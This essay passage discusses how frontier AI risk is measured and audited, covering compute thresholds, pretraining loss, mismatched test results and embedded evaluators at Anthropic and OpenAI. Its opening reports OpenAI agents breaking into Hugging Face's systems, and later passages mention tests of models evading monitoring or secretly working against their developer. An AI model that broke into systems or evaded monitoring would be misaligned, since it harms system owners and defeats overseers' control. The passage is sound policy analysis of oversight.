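A big advantage of compute as a proxy is that a developer knows it roughly before training starts, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and combining it with other measures. The laws mostly use compute this way, but a filter has to catch the models that matter. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone.

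Part of the problem is that developers now train models differently. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining took up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably meant a more capable model. Epoch AI explains that developers now get much of their improvement from other techniques, such as training a model on text that another model wrote. Regulators often leave the compute used for these techniques out of the total.

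The larger problem is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. So Anthropic's proposal would help, but not for long unless lawmakers keep lowering the threshold. Each reduction would also cover more models that pose little risk. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The true number could be lower if their starting estimates were too high.

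Nesov thinks compute is still useful despite the disclosure, and that what matters is how much of it a dangerous capability requires. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶, which is beyond most organisations. Other commenters in the thread were more worried, because an international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters would miss smaller secret projects.

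Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different proxy, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in training methods, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

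Kaplan also points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a finished model look less capable, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests on finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research AI is doing. These measure risk more directly than compute does, but they come later and depend on tests with the same coverage and recognition problems as safety benchmarks.

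### Testing a stand-in for the product

Outside test results can also differ from a company's figures because the two sides tested different things. In October 2026 a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had seven chatbots tested with questions about how to vote in the US midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of all the answers were wrong or out of date, as were about one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to call the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

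If so, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's error rate. The website and the developer interface could still make different mistakes even if their totals are similar. Putting each question through both on the same day and counting the questions that only one got wrong would show whether they do. The right interface to test depends on the claim. Results from the developer interface are a proxy for what voters see on the website, but a direct measure for a company building its own voting guide on Claude.

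Sometimes evaluators remove safeguards on purpose. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests they had run on each other's models. Both had relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Claude 4 models did less well on jailbreaks that targeted their training. That shows where the training was weak, but a user of the finished product would also have had to get past the other safeguards. Both companies had also released newer models by the time they published.

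Tests of an early version of a model can also stand in for tests of the released one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Testing an early version gives evaluators time to find problems, but the developer may then change the model, so the results may not hold for the released version.

### When a rerun gives a different score

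In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and check its work), given the model more computing time per problem, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI had also changed the model before release.

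Outside and company figures can differ even when both are reported accurately. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a single attempt. Its expected score is 10% if the evaluator allows one attempt per problem, but about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) if the evaluator allows four independent attempts and counts any success.

Independent tests can also produce low scores because the evaluator had less time. METR tested o3 shortly before its release and, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, expected more effort to produce higher scores. For a dangerous skill, the higher score is usually the safer one to plan around, since a determined attacker won't stop after a few hours. The lower score is more useful to a customer who wants to know how often an ordinary request succeeds.

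The same caution applies to Kaplan's comparison of companies. On Anthropic's capability index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This difference in configuration could account for some or all of the three-point lead.

### Replacing estimates with access

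In 2026, METR examined records inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the result with earlier expectations. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If AI caused over half of a doubling, it contributed a factor of at least about 1.5. But METR's interval for the overall rate runs from 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt may have been closer than the central figures suggest.

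Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that harder to argue. Outsiders had therefore overestimated Anthropic's compute and underestimated its rate of progress. Underestimating how quickly its training methods were improving would explain both errors.

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the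 details would have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment much as they would rely on a rater's grade, although METR had far better evidence than most raters get.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to longer arrangements, with these terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Set questions for each assessor |
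| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, code, data and staff, as each assessment requires |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and restrictions on talking to staff |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
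| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but some findings from staff need OpenAI's confirmation |

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR has six people at Anthropic and works under the most generous of three sets of terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, works under the least generous set and needs permission to publish.

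METR may be unable to check a compute figure with the formula based on parameter count, because it is barred from seeing model architecture. It could instead use records of how many chips were used and for how many hours. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that embedded evaluators monitor the allocation of compute, among other figures.

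ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research has six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice.

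Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't allow OpenAI to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Readers would then at least know that there is a gap and who caused it, which they can rarely learn from a missing benchmark score.

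These terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This concerns Von Arx because colleagues often point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

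Even the better terms may achieve little with so few people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that whatever they don't get to will go unreviewed. Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but bank examiners work in teams and follow procedures established over decades. Regulators also choose which examiners to send, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them.

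Outside evaluators' need for a company's permission matters less when the alternative is a guess. METR's finding changed many people's view of how fast Anthropic was moving, in a direction the company had no obvious reason to want. But companies with more to hide are presumably less likely to invite evaluators in, so METR's findings at Anthropic are poor evidence about a developer that has refused them access.

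On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The commitments are also voluntary, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law can ensure that every developer complies. His proposal for one, described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), would require embedded assessors and testing by government agencies or licensed auditors. It would also let regulators block the release of a model they found too dangerous.
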